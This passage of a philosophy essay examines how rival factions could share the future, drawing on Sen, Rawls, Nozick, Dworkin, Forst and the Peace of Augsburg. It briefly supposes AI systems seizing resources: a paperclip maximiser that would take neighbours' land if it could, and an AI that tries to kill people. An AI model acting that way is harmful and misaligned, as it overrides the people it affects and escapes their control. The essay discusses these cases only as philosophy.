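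Sen's example makes waiving a right look easier than it is, because there is only one copy of the book and Prude can keep it from Lewd by taking it. But if the herders close their sheds and the miners go on digging, the herders get −3, which is worse than before. Neither faction should give way unless the other does too, so they need a contract.

Many critics think that liberalism, too, recommends a contract. Chang cites Russell Hardin, who considers the right to exchange one of the most important liberal rights, and Brian Barry, who held that liberalism protects a person's sphere against unwanted interference but not against the person's own decision to trade it. Holbo thought that two people freely making a ridiculous bargain posed no problem at all for liberalism.

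The economist Pedro Schwartz, writing for Econlib, adds that ownership would resolve the conflict. If Lewd owned the only copy, he could sell it to Prude at a high price, and Prude could lock it away. Unlike in Gibbard's result, nobody would read the book, and Lewd would accept what was his worst outcome because the money compensates him. Schwartz complains that Sen's theory has no place for property. But the herders and miners already have property, since each controls a domain, and this alone doesn't help them. They also need to be able to make an agreement and rely on it.

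Sen accepted that people may in general trade rights of this kind, but he had several doubts about whether trade solves the problem. One was that Gibbard's system always sacrifices a person's preferences about his own life and never those about other people's lives. Chang answers that the person himself ranks his preferences about others higher. Prude cares more about Lewd's reading than about his own, so we would overrule him by putting his own reading first.

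Sen also doubted that anyone could enforce the contract. Lewd can hand over the book, but he can't easily make sure that Prude reads it rather than just turning the pages. An authority that did make sure would have to watch a man reading in his own home, and Sen thought such policing would itself intrude on liberty. A commenter on Holbo's post argued that if Lewd picks up another copy a week later, the state must fine him for reading a novel, and imprison him if he won't pay. Another commenter replied that the story makes sense only as a private understanding between friends, and that no liberal state would enforce such a contract.

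Chang regards these as practical difficulties, which don't affect whether the trade would be good if it could happen, and Sen conceded as much. But these difficulties matter a great deal for a settlement, and they vary with the practice. The herders can see from a distance whether anyone is digging up a mountain, but the miners would need inspectors in the herders' domain to see inside the sheds. If the contract covered prayer, or what people may simulate on their own computers, the inspectors would have to look into nearly everything. The factions would give up some of the privacy that separate domains were supposed to provide in exchange for a better outcome.

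Finally, Sen doubted that the two men would want the contract. Someone who thinks people should read what they like and let others do the same may refuse to bargain over what another man reads, even if he would enjoy the result. Chang thinks this removes the paradox, because a man who turns down the bargain doesn't prefer it, all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to respect. Sen replied that both men might still be happier with the bargain, and that happiness was what he had in mind. Chang finds it hard to see why we should press a benefit on people who have decided to do without it.

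Chang seems right that no conflict remains in that case. But it disappeared because at least one of the men chose not to act on his wishes about the other's life. He still has those wishes, so his values haven't become parochial. He shows the kind of restraint that Carlsmith showed towards other people's gardens. Sen put much weight on such restraint. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, which Econlib quotes, he wrote that the eventual guarantee of individual freedom lies in values that respect other people's privacy and choices, not in any mechanism of collective choice. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, held that reflecting on the paradox can bear on how people form their preferences when their lives depend on one another. Schwartz doubts that civilised habits are enough and puts more faith in markets and property. Relying on habits is compatible with relying on markets and property,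 since a contract that nobody can police depends heavily on the habits of those who sign it.

*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) looks at an earlier stage, when the members of a community agree on which rights to have. If they choose well which actions to protect, conflicts of Sen's kind should be rare and the losses small. Founders who knew about the sheds and the mountain could leave both practices out of the rights they grant, and the community would then need no later contract. This would be much harder if the founders were writing rules for millions of years and couldn't foresee what their descendants would do or object to.

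### Efficient settlements and fair ones

The Pareto principle ranks one outcome above another only when everybody prefers it. Sen's theorem therefore concerns efficiency, in the economist's sense that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. It shows that rights over domains can lead to inefficient outcomes, but not how often they will or how much the factions would lose.

Whether a settlement is fair is a separate question. Suppose the herders are indifferent to the mountain, while the miners still hate the sheds. The herders get 1 and the miners get −2. This outcome is efficient, because any change that pleased the miners would make the herders worse off, and the conflict Sen's theorem describes doesn't arise. The miners may still have a just complaint, or they may merely be intolerant. We can't tell which from the numbers, because it depends on what goes on in the sheds and whether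 it wrongs anyone.

A contract can also be efficient without being fair. If a small, hungry faction sells its right to worship to a rich neighbour in return for grain, both sides prefer the bargain to what they had before. The commenter who objected to enforcing Lewd's promise had cases like this in mind, including offers to pay drug addicts to be sterilised. Giving the whole world to one sect that always wants more statues of its founder is also efficient, because any change would leave the sect worse off. The settlement between the original herders and miners is inefficient but treats them alike, since their positions are symmetrical and both end up with −2.

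## Liberal neutrality and preferences about other people's lives

The miners want the herders' sheds closed, but they cannot force this under a settlement that leaves each faction in charge of its own domain. Its defenders can say that they are not judging the sheds, only stopping one faction's view of a good life from governing another faction's domain. This is the liberal principle of neutrality, that political rules should not be designed to favour one view of the good life or depend on one for their justification. If the defenders are right, a settlement can set aside everybody's whole-world values without taking sides.

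### Neutral aims and unequal effects

Neutrality of aim, also called neutrality of justification, concerns the reasons for a rule, while neutrality of effect concerns how well different ways of life do under it. Suppose a town bans open fires during a drought. The ban is neutral in aim, because its purpose is to prevent wildfires, but not in effect, because it most burdens a sect that worships around bonfires. If the council had banned fires because it thought bonfire worship was idolatry, the ban would be neutral in neither aim nor effect.

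The American philosopher John Rawls looked for principles of justice that people with opposed religions and philosophies could all accept. He claimed only that his principles were neutral in aim, because he thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Any principles of justice will rule out some ways of life, such as those that depend on slavery. Other ways of life will be legal but die out anyway. Rawls's example is a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and suppresses its rivals. He agreed with the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin that no society has room for every worthwhile way of life, and thought we could regret such a loss without calling it an injustice. He also admitted that his principles have moral content, since they rest on an ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. He hoped people could share this ideal without sharing a religion.

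Nozick was far more hostile to the state than Rawls, but he took a similar view of unequal effects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines a society in which some men are potential rapists and no women are. A law against rape would restrict only men, but it would be absurd to call it sexist, because the reason for it has nothing to do with which sex it favours. Anyone who calls a rule non-neutral must therefore show that it lacks a justification independent of whom it favours. Nozick left open what to say about a rule that has a good justification but survives only because of whom it benefits. A settlement could easily produce such a rule, since factions with parochial values might support separate domains because the arrangement suits them, and appeal to liberty because that sounds better.

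Another reason not to aim for equal effects is that doing so would give a faction more of the world the more it objected to its neighbours having resources. In the earlier example, two factions have half the world each. One is indifferent to its neighbour and the other values each unit of its neighbour's resources at −3, so their totals are 0.5 and −1. Even if we treat those totals as comparable, which is generous, the settlement could make them equal only by giving the objecting faction 80% of the world, which leaves each faction with a total of 0.2. If the objecting faction valued its neighbour's resources at −8, it would be entitled to 90%.

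Rawls objected to a related proposal that the state should make religious liberty equally useful to everyone. Some believers think they must go on pilgrimages or build magnificent cathedrals, while others need only a quiet room. The state would have to spend far more on the cathedral builders, and Rawls expected this to cause deep religious conflict, perhaps civil strife.

### Doctrines that apply to everything

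In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) distinguished a political conception of justice from a general and comprehensive doctrine. A political conception is a moral view about only a society's main political, social and economic institutions, and it draws on ideas already familiar in a democratic culture. A doctrine is general if it applies to a wide range of subjects, and comprehensive if it includes ideas about what is valuable in life and what sort of person one ought to be. Catholicism is both, and so are the liberalisms of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, who defended free institutions by appealing to ideals of autonomy and individuality that many citizens do not share.

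Rawls classed utilitarianism as a comprehensive doctrine, like Catholicism, even though nobody has to believe in God to accept it. His reason was that its one principle is supposed to cover everything from friendships to the law of nations, with politics as just one application. Under a settlement designed to produce as much happiness as possible, monks and conservationists would have to accept the utilitarians' view of what matters.

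Rawls thought that free people would keep disagreeing about that question, and that only an oppressive state could keep them all loyal to a single answer. People who want to justify an institution to those who disagree with them therefore have to start from premises that both sides accept. They do not have to think that the other doctrines are false or that the truth is unimportant. Rawls compared this to religious toleration, which a devout person can support. He hoped that utilitarians, too, could find their own reasons to join what he called an overlapping consensus on liberal principles.

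A comprehensive doctrine need not involve whole-world values. A monastic rule may govern every hour of a monk's day without concerning anyone outside the monastery. Conversely, someone may want elephants to survive everywhere without having any general view about how to live. Rawls's argument therefore doesn't apply only to whole-world values, since it also rules out basing the settlement on the monks' rule. But once the settlement is in place, the monks can live by their rule in full, whereas the utilitarian can act on her doctrine only in the part of the world she controls.

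The settlement also needs a way to measure what each faction is due without consulting anyone's doctrine. Rawls used primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that he first defended them as normally useful whatever a person's plan of life. Critics described plans of life for which one or another of these goods was useless, and Rawls had to find a different defence, based on the moral powers of free and equal persons. Thomas Nagel complained that primary goods are worth more to some ways of life than to others and that the theory had a strong individualistic bias. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) listed the charge of arbitrary bias towards individualism among the misunderstandings he wanted to remove.

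A share of the world's resources is much like a primary good because it is useful for almost any purpose. But it is far more useful to a monastery than to a faction that wants some practice to exist nowhere. A settlement that measures claims in shares therefore favours the monastery, even if nobody intends it to.

### Leaving some wishes out of the count

A settlement might instead consist of whichever rules best satisfy everyone's preferences in total. This is dangerous for small factions, though it looks even-handed. Chang discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is there. A utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that no real majority has hatreds that intense. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be intense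 if the majority is large enough. For example, if removal harmed each victim a thousand times as much as it pleased each bigot, it would still raise the total once there were more than a thousand bigots for every victim. A tiny faction in a crowded galaxy could be outnumbered by far more than that.

Dworkin's solution was to leave out external preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences counts some people twice, which violates people's right to equal consideration when goods and opportunities are assigned.

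In one of his examples, a community must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 will use neither but admire athletes. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins 45 to 40. If the admirers' preferences also count, the pool wins 55 to 45. Each swimmer then benefits from his own preference and from the preferences of people who want him to succeed.

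The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that this is not double counting. Each of the hundred people has one preference, so a tally that leaves out the 15 admirers treats them as if they did not exist. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. Dworkin's better argument is that once the admirers' wishes count, what the swimmers get depends partly on what other people think of them. By the same rule, a despised group would get less than its own needs justify. That is a good reason for a settlement to ignore contempt when it assigns domains.

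That argument is a weaker reason to ignore kind preferences. Dworkin's rule also excludes a rich woman's wish that strangers' children should have enough to eat. He could reply that the children's own need for food already counts, so they lose nothing. But this reply works only for those whose interests are counted, and the interests of animals, old forests and people not yet born may not be. A faction's request that no animal should suffer doesn't count another voter's preference twice, and ignoring it may leave the animals unrepresented. Counting the animals' interests directly would require a view about which creatures matter, and the factions disagree about that too.

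The same faction might also dislike having its view treated as a preference. Its members want the slaughterhouses closed because they believe slaughterhouses are wrong, not to spare themselves distress, and they think slaughterhouses would be wrong even if nobody minded them. Leaving their wishes out of a sum doesn't show that this belief is mistaken, and neither would counting their wishes and finding them outweighed.

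The two kinds of preference can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a faction asks for a wide belt of empty space around its domain. This is a wish about its own surroundings, but the faction may have it only because it despises its neighbours. Dworkin thought that when white students wanted white classmates, racial contempt contaminated that apparently personal preference.

The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, proposed a narrower exclusion, which would leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but not benevolent ones. He argued that we help other people get what they want because we feel goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Chang retells an example from Sen that supports this. A poor man might gain as much satisfaction from a tax on a rich man as from permission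 to torture him, and the rich man might lose the same amount either way. Anyone who looks only at how much satisfaction each man has must call the two outcomes equally good.

Harsanyi's rule counts the rich woman's concern for hungry children and the other faction's concern for animals. Its weakness is that many people who interfere with others are not malicious. The participants in Cologne who took away a stranger's impatient option mostly thought they were helping. Believers who want to save unbelievers from damnation may be more determined to interfere because they feel great goodwill towards them. Harsanyi would count their wishes in full, so his rule would protect a small faction from its neighbours' spite but not from their zeal. Dworkin's rule protects the faction from both, but it also ignores people who are right to be concerned.

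### Imperialists, missionaries and the rest

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a "framework for utopia" that involves no counting. Anyone may found a community and try to persuade others to join. The only government above the communities is a minimal state, which protects people against force and theft and enforces contracts. A community may ban books or require its members to share all their property, as long as they joined voluntarily. Monks, libertines, communists and capitalists can all try out their ideas in separate communities.

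Nozick divides utopians into three groups according to what they hope for and what they would do to get it:

- Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist and survive, so that anyone who wishes can live in it. They can support the framework wholeheartedly.
- Missionary utopians want everyone to live in their kind of community, but only if everyone chooses it. They will support the framework without much admiring the variety it allows.
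- Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one kind of community. They will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

Missionaries have whole-world values, since they care how people live in every community. So such values alone don't prevent a faction from accepting a world of separate communities. Whether it accepts one depends on whether it is willing to use force.

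Some missionaries believe God wants only sincere worship, so by their own values a forced conversion achieves nothing. Someone who opposes slaughterhouses has no such reason to avoid force, because a spared animal is just as well off whether its owner had a change of heart or was afraid of the police. She needs a principle, separate from her values about animals, against using force in other people's domains. A utilitarian is in much the same position, because utilitarianism by itself recommends force whenever it would lead to more happiness.

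Nozick nevertheless expects almost every utopian to accept the framework at some point, because each thinks that his community is the best and that good and rational people would freely choose it. The exception is someone who believes that people are incurably corrupt and that the best way of life must be imposed on them for ever. Nozick's argument may explain why utopians would agree to the framework, but they would agree because of predictions that can't all come true. A missionary who won no converts for a very long time might start to reconsider the use of force.

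Many critics have complained that the framework isn't neutral because it shuts out imperialists. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, replies that it forbids imperialist behaviour but not imperialist communities. Imperialists may run their own community as they like, and there may be no other community they would rather belong to. But they would prefer the same community to exist in a different world, where everyone else obeyed them or agreed with them.

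Bader also argues that ruling out imperialist behaviour requires no moral premise. By definition, he says, a utopia has to be best for everyone in it, so it can satisfy only preferences that everyone could in principle satisfy together. That limits it to people's preferences about their own communities, since an imperialist, who has preferences about other people's communities, can be fully satisfied only if nobody disagrees with him.

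This is an elegant argument, but it will persuade only those who want a world that is best for everyone. An imperialist wants a world that is best by his own standards, and Bader's definition gives him no reason to want anything else. Preferences about one's own community can also conflict, as when two faiths want to build on the same hill. Bader avoids this difficulty because he considers only preferences about institutions, but a settlement also has to divide land.

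Bader accepts a related complaint from another critic, Fowler, that the minimal state forces its ideals on the communities. People can choose their community but not the arrangement that governs relations between communities. Any such arrangement, including the minimal state, imposes something on those who would have preferred a different one.

Nozick considered people who are made very unhappy just by knowing that nonconformists live somewhere in their country. He denied that the nonconformists harm them or violate their rights, but he thought a small community was different because its members can't avoid seeing what offends them. Pointing to distance may therefore answer a complaint about one's own distress, but not a complaint about what is happening to someone else.

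### A lawful future full of paperclips

The law-abiding paperclip sect in Carlsmith's imaginary neighbourhood shows what liberal norms can permit. The sect appears in the 1960s. Its members are kind and cooperative, but also cleverer, more productive and better organised than other people. Their work makes everyone richer and healthier. Their numbers grow quickly, they own more and more of the economy, and they gain political influence more honestly than many of their rivals. In the story, analysts expect the sect to become more powerful than all other groups combined within a few decades, and to largely determine humanity's future.

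Carlsmith asks us to assume that the sect will respect other people's rights and gardens even once it owns most of the universe, and that it won't hide any suffering in its heaps of paperclips. Every trade was voluntary, informed and beneficial to both sides, so it is hard to find a point at which a liberal could justify using force. By the norms Carlsmith describes, people may defend themselves against an AI that tries to kill them, even with force that would be wrong in other circumstances, but they may not use force against a neighbour who is better at business. They may compete with the sect for distant galaxies that don't belong to anyone yet, but Carlsmith compares this to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited land, not to a war against an invader.

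The waste is still catastrophic by Carlsmith's own values. He cites an estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, and nearly all of them would become paperclips. If everyone else ended up with a thousandth of the universe, then on the simplest view he would judge that only a thousandth of the possible value had been realized. A person with parochial values and a comfortable garden would think nothing had been lost.

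The story also raises a problem for share-preserving pluralism, because the other groups do not keep their shares. Nobody copies the sect's methods successfully, perhaps because nobody else is clever or organised enough. Liberal norms protect people's current property but don't guarantee anyone a fixed share of future property. To preserve shares, a settlement would also need a rule limiting lawful gains.

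Such a rule could be neutral in aim. The settlement might forbid any faction to own more than a tenth of all galaxies, whatever it wanted them for, because that much power would endanger the other factions. If the limit applied only to people who make paperclips, on the ground that paperclips are pointless, it would rest on a view about what is worth making. But the neutral version would restrict a faction devoted to joy and friendship just as strictly. Carlsmith asks a smaller question of this kind, whether one may tax rich paperclip-makers to help the many poor people who would rather make staples, but doesn't answer it.

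He doubts that liberal norms are enough even for a minimally good future. Love, joy and consciousness could disappear through a series of lawful transactions. To prevent this, some people who care about them would need enough power to preserve them.

### Restraint and what it costs

Critics of neutrality can use this to argue that a rule is not neutral if it denies some factions nearly everything they want and requires no sacrifice from others, whatever its designers intended. When a settlement requires everyone to mind their own domain, monks who want to be left alone give up nothing, because they would have written the same rule. The utilitarian has to accept that most of the universe will go to uses she considers pointless or worse.

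Liberals reply that the settlement limits how the utilitarian may use power but does not require her to change her values. She may still believe that her neighbours waste their galaxies, say so, try to convert them, or offer to buy them out. In return, she is safe from every other faction that would like to improve her domain by force. Carlsmith adds that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for coercion, the more they must expect either violence or uniformity. He applies the same reasoning to AI systems that can be wronged and that already live among us. If we deny them any influence merely because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we could use the same argument against a great many humans.

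The reply is that neutrality is fair even though it burdens some factions more than others. As Nozick said, defending that claim requires an independent reason for the rule. Peace and equal respect are two such reasons, and many factions with whole-world values could accept one or both without giving up anything they believe.

But the line between restraint and a change of values is less clear than liberals suggest. Some doctrines require believers to enforce the truth, so a believer who leaves heretics alone disobeys her faith. Rules that require restraint can also change people's values over several generations. Rawls thought that children in sects which reject the modern world should still learn that leaving their religion is not a crime. He admitted that this might lead some of them towards a more liberal outlook, and said that we may have to accept such consequences, often with regret.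 Over millions of years, a right to leave one's faction could change which factions exist.

Carlsmith does not claim that liberalism is a fully "neutral arbiter", since it forbids some uses of one's own backyard, such as torture, and he thinks that deciding which uses to forbid probably requires values that not every possible agent shares. He thinks the best version of liberalism would still leave room for peaceful people, or peaceful machines, who were unusual only in loving paperclips. A settlement like this could be neutral between paperclips and cathedrals, but it would favor leaving other factions' domains alone over conquering them.

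## Toleration, truce and consensus among factions that object to one another

People can leave other domains alone and still care what happens in them, which is the best answer to the charge that share-preserving pluralism suits only people with parochial values. To tolerate something is to put up with it despite judging it wrong, for a reason that outweighs the objection. Toleration therefore requires caring what others do, and monks who never think about their neighbours have nothing to tolerate. Herders who hold a mountain sacred are tolerant if they leave the miners alone because they think each faction should govern its own domain.

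### Objecting and holding back

The German philosopher Rainer Forst divides toleration into three components. His *Between Domination and Justice* begins with ordinary cases, such as a friend's opinion or the smell of a particular food. We say we tolerate these things only if something about them bothers us, which is the objection component. The acceptance component consists of reasons for putting up with them anyway. These reasons outweigh the objection but don't remove it, so we still dislike the smell. The rejection component consists of reasons too serious for acceptance to outweigh, and it sets the limit of what we will tolerate.

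Suppose the miners think the herders' crowded sheds are wrong, but also think each faction should run its own domain. They would drop the second view if the herders started keeping people in the sheds. The miners then have all three components, and they sort other people's conduct into what they approve of, what they think is wrong but tolerable, and what they will not tolerate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* adds that restraint has to be voluntary. People who hold back only because they are powerless are enduring what they dislike rather than tolerating it. But a weak faction is still tolerant if it would leave others alone after becoming strong. We therefore can't tell whether a weak faction is tolerant just by watching it behave peacefully.

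Restraint is also not always admirable. If it were enough to make someone virtuous, a racist would become more virtuous the more hatred he restrained. Forst thinks we should want him to stop being a racist, since his objection is itself the problem. Likewise, a faction that regards its neighbours as vermin but leaves them in peace is better than one that attacks them, but it shows them little respect.

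Toleration depends on reasons from outside itself, such as a religious doctrine, a wish for peace or a principle of equal respect. Forst's *Toleration in Conflict* describes it as containing and defusing a dispute while the clash of convictions remains.

The charge of parochialism therefore needs restating, because liberals can accept that some people care about what happens in other people's domains. But they must assume that these people have a weightier reason to leave those domains alone. The strategy-stealing argument concerns what factions are able to do, so it does not obviously supply such a reason.

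### Permission, coexistence, respect and esteem

Forst distinguishes four conceptions of toleration, which differ in how the parties relate to one another and why they refrain from interfering. The oldest laws of toleration mostly fit the permission conception, in which an authority or a majority lets a minority live by its beliefs on terms the stronger side sets. In the Edict of Nantes of 1598, the French king permitted Protestants to live in his kingdom without being harassed or forced to act against their consciences. A later king revoked the edict in 1685. Goethe was describing this kind of toleration when he wrote that to tolerate means to insult.

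Under the coexistence conception of toleration, groups of about equal strength tolerate one another because each sees that this serves its interests better than fighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may not produce much trust, because a group that becomes stronger may no longer see any reason to be tolerant.

People who hold the respect conception regard one another as political equals despite deep disagreement about how to live. They want common rules that everyone can accept and that do not favour one community. Some would treat everybody identically and keep religion out of public life, as French authorities did when they kept headscarves out of state schools. Others would make exceptions for ways of life that identical rules burden more heavily. Those designing a settlement face the same choice. Giving every faction one compact domain treats them identically,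 but a people with relatives in twelve domains may need a right to travel that nobody else wants.

The esteem conception is more demanding still, because it requires people to find something valuable in a way of life they think partly mistaken. A monk might admire the miners' courage and skill while deploring what they do to the mountain.

Strategy-stealing can support coexistence. If rivals can copy any method a faction could use to get ahead, a prudent faction may conclude that it would lose a great deal in a struggle and gain nothing. But Taylor's proof applies only to majorities. A faction with 2% of the world, facing an alliance with the other 98%, depends on the alliance's permission unless the allies have another reason to spare it.

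Respect and esteem don't follow from equal ability. A paperclip maximiser might leave its neighbours alone because it discovers that they can match its every move, but it would still have no objection to taking their land if it could.

### What keeps a truce and what keeps a consensus

Rawls made a similar distinction in his 1987 paper on overlapping consensus. His standard example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators draft the terms so that both states know neither would gain by breaking them. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

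An overlapping consensus, as Rawls describes it, differs in three respects. People agree on a conception of justice, which is a moral idea, and not just on a set of arrangements. They accept it on moral grounds. And they go on supporting it even if their own doctrine becomes dominant. In his main example, three people support basic liberties for different reasons. A religious believer thinks faith must be free, a follower of Kant or Mill holds a wider liberal philosophy, and a third person has no complete philosophy but thinks that the values of fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

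Rawls distinguishes a truce from a consensus by asking whether toleration would survive a shift in power. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so if either had accepted toleration, it would have dropped it on becoming dominant. Rawls adds that groups like this do little damage while they are small and likely to stay small, because most people can be confident that power will remain with those who support toleration for its own sake.

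A division of the future that rests on equal ability to compete looks like a truce by this test. Each faction stays in its own domain because it can't expect to win anyone else's. If one faction found a method the others couldn't copy, the strategy-stealing argument would give it no reason to keep to its own domain.

The argument's defenders have a good answer, though. Rawls feared that a truce would break when power shifted, but the strategy-stealing assumption implies that no faction can pull ahead of others its size. If the assumption is true, that shift never happens, and a truce could last as long as any consensus. The chapter *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026) considers whether the moral basis of stability is as crucial as Rawls thought. A faction that mainly wants to survive might decide that it isn't, provided that the truce holds.

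But power can shift while every share stays the same. If ten factions have 10% each, six of them could form an alliance overnight, and the other four would face an opponent with 60%. In Taylor's game of naming numbers, the outsiders get almost nothing even though they are as capable as anyone else. Constant shares would prevent one way for a truce to fail, but it could still fail through alliances.

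Values can change too, and a truce reflects what the parties wanted when they made it. A faction that once saw its neighbours' rituals as a harmless waste may come to see them as an abomination, and may then find terms it had long accepted intolerable. Christiano listed value drift between generations among the ways his assumption could fail.

New means of interference could also upset a truce between factions that remain equally capable. One example would be a weapon that destroys any defence but works only for whoever fires first. If one faction can build it, the others presumably can too, by strategy-stealing. The factions would still be equally capable but much less safe, since each would have to fear that another was about to fire. An easy way of changing minds at a distance would be less violent but might be just as hard for the factions to tolerate.

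### When the stakes outweigh the risk

A faction may also break a truce because it thinks its cause is worth the risk. A hypothetical war illustrates when equal strength would fail to deter such a faction. Take the earlier model, in which a faction with a share *s* of the world values other people's resources at −*k* per unit. Suppose it can fight everybody else, with a chance of winning equal to its share. The war destroys a fraction *d* of all resources, and the winner takes the rest.

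- Peace is worth *s* − *k*(1 − *s*) to the faction.
- War is worth *s*(1 − *d*) − (1 − *s*)*k*(1 − *d*), which equals the value of peace multiplied by (1 − *d*).

Suppose a faction holds half the world and war would destroy a fifth of everything. A parochial faction gets 0.5 from peace and expects 0.4 from war, so it keeps the truce. A faction with a *k* of 3 gets −1 from peace and expects −0.8 from war, so it should fight, even though its chance of winning is no better.

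Multiplying by (1 − *d*) lowers a positive total and raises a negative one toward zero. In this model, then, a faction prefers war of any destructiveness exactly when it would prefer a lifeless universe to the division it has. Small factions reach that point at a lower *k* than large ones. Making war more destructive makes it less attractive to factions with a positive total and more attractive to those with a negative one.

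Real factions would often be more cautious than those in the model, which leaves out the wish to stay alive and promises that people feel bound to keep. It also treats an even chance of owning the world as no worse than owning half of it for certain. But the factions would need to have these reasons for restraint already, because equal ability to compete does not provide them.

Rawls considered people who say that the salvation of a whole people depends on some question and that settling it rightly would justify civil war. He thought that others may then have no alternative but to deny this, even though doing so asserts part of their own doctrine, which he had hoped they could avoid. People who want an agreement on principles can give that answer, but it does nothing for a truce unless the zealots come to believe it.

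### The Peace of Augsburg

The princes of the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, tried a division of this kind in 1555. They were largely independent of the emperor, their nominal ruler. After two wars over religion and power, the imperial assembly approved a religious peace at Augsburg on 25 September (German History in Documents and Images, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*). Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised not to make war on each other over religion or force each other to abandon their faith. Each ruler could choose between the two religions for his own territory. Brady's *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* traces the famous summary of this principle, *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose the regime, his the religion"), to a law professor writing in 1586.

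Both faiths claimed to be true for everyone, so the parties' values were not parochial. Both sides still looked forward to Christians reuniting. They agreed to keep the peace until then, and to keep it even if councils and discussions failed to reunite them. Both said they wanted to end the mistrust between them and save the nation from ruin. So factions with whole-world values can agree to separate domains when they are tired enough of fighting.

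The terms also limited missionary work. No ruler was allowed to induce another ruler's subjects to change their religion, or to protect them if they did. The missionaries in Nozick's framework, who hope to win everyone over by persuasion, would have found this hard to accept.

The freedom belonged to rulers. A Lutheran baker in a Catholic territory generally had to conform or leave, though he could sell his property, pay what he owed and take his family with him. Free cities where people already practised both religions were to keep both. The treaty excluded Calvinists, Anabaptists and other dissenters who belonged to neither faith.

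The peace did not preserve shares very well, because a ruler who changed his religion could take his territory with him. Catholics had most to fear from the conversion of bishops and abbots, many of whom governed land as princes. One clause, the Ecclesiastical Reservation, therefore required any of them who left the Catholic faith to give up his office and its income. The two sides couldn't agree on this clause, so Ferdinand, the emperor's brother, imposed it by imperial authority. According to Brady, the Protestants never formally recognised it. A separate declaration let Protestant nobles and townspeople in the bishops' lands keep their religion, but the Catholics did not recognise that, so the two sides had no agreement on the points most likely to move territory between them.

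In the 1580s the archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant and tried to keep his lands, and Catholic forces drove him out in a five-year war. Few of the Empire's people and little of its land were involved, but he was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor. A small change in shares can matter a great deal if it changes who controls a common institution.

Brady nevertheless judges the peace a success within limits. It withstood religious wars in neighbouring France and the Netherlands and governed relations between the two sides for sixty-three years, until 1618. By then the imperial assembly had stopped meeting, and religious tension had crippled the court meant to settle disputes. The Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) dates the start of the Thirty Years' War to the attempt by a Catholic emperor, Ferdinand II, to enforce religious uniformity. The war killed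 nearly 20% of Germany's population.

The collapse partly fits Rawls's account. In 1629, when Catholic armies were winning, Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return church lands taken since the 1550s. He used a new advantage to press an old claim, as Rawls would expect of a party to a truce. But changing beliefs and unsettled terms had weakened the truce before this decisive shift in power ended it. Calvinism, which the peace did not cover, had spread since the 1560s, and Catholicism had revived since about 1580. The handbook chapter *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* describes the peace as a compromise with many omissions and ambiguities, which led to further conflicts.

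### What changed in 1648

The treaties of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War, confirmed the Peace of Augsburg and corrected some of its faults. The negotiators added Calvinism as a third lawful faith, though the treaty text in German History in Documents and Images still forbids the toleration of any other. They also left disputed church property with whichever side had held it on 1 January 1624, and allowed subjects who had practised their religion in that year to continue. This was close to a rule for preserving shares, because a ruler who converted or won a battle after 1648 was no longer supposed to gain churches and monasteries as a result.

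People whose faith had no established rights in 1624 received some protection too. They could worship at home, attend services in the neighbourhood and send their children to schools of their own confession. Brady writes that princes could no longer force dissenters to emigrate, but one clause of the treaty still provides for the property of a subject whose lord orders him to leave. Brady also records that some 10,500 Lutherans left the lands of the archbishop of Salzburg in 1730–31 rather than become Catholics. He calls their expulsion illegal and describes them as the Empire's last religious exiles.

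The change most useful to a minority was a voting rule. When the imperial assembly divided along religious lines, neither side could outvote the other, and they had to negotiate until they agreed. A settlement among ten factions, for example, could adopt the same rule to stop an alliance of six from deciding what the other four may do in their own domains. But any faction could then block a change that nearly everyone wanted.

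The parties accepted limits on their freedom to argue in exchange for peace. Magistrates had to forbid anyone to attack the religious peace in preaching, teaching or writing. A faction that was willing to renounce force but expected to win people over in debate might think this too much to give up.

The arrangement remained part of the Empire's constitution until the early nineteenth century. Brady thinks it restored internal peace by removing the effects of the religious division from public life. Catholics and Protestants still thought each other wrong about salvation, but they had fewer chances to gain land or votes by prevailing in that dispute.

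### In defence of truces

The British philosopher John Gray thinks liberals are wrong to treat a modus vivendi as second best. His *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), which Ferrara quotes at length in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* (2018), contrasts two ideas of what toleration is for. On one view, people tolerate different ways of life in the hope that reason will eventually bring everyone to agree. On the other, which Gray prefers, toleration is a condition of peace among ways of life that will continue to differ. He judges a government by how well it mediates conflicts of value, including those between rival ideas of justice. A review in the London Review of Books (2001) called this second face of liberalism "morally more emaciated" than the first.

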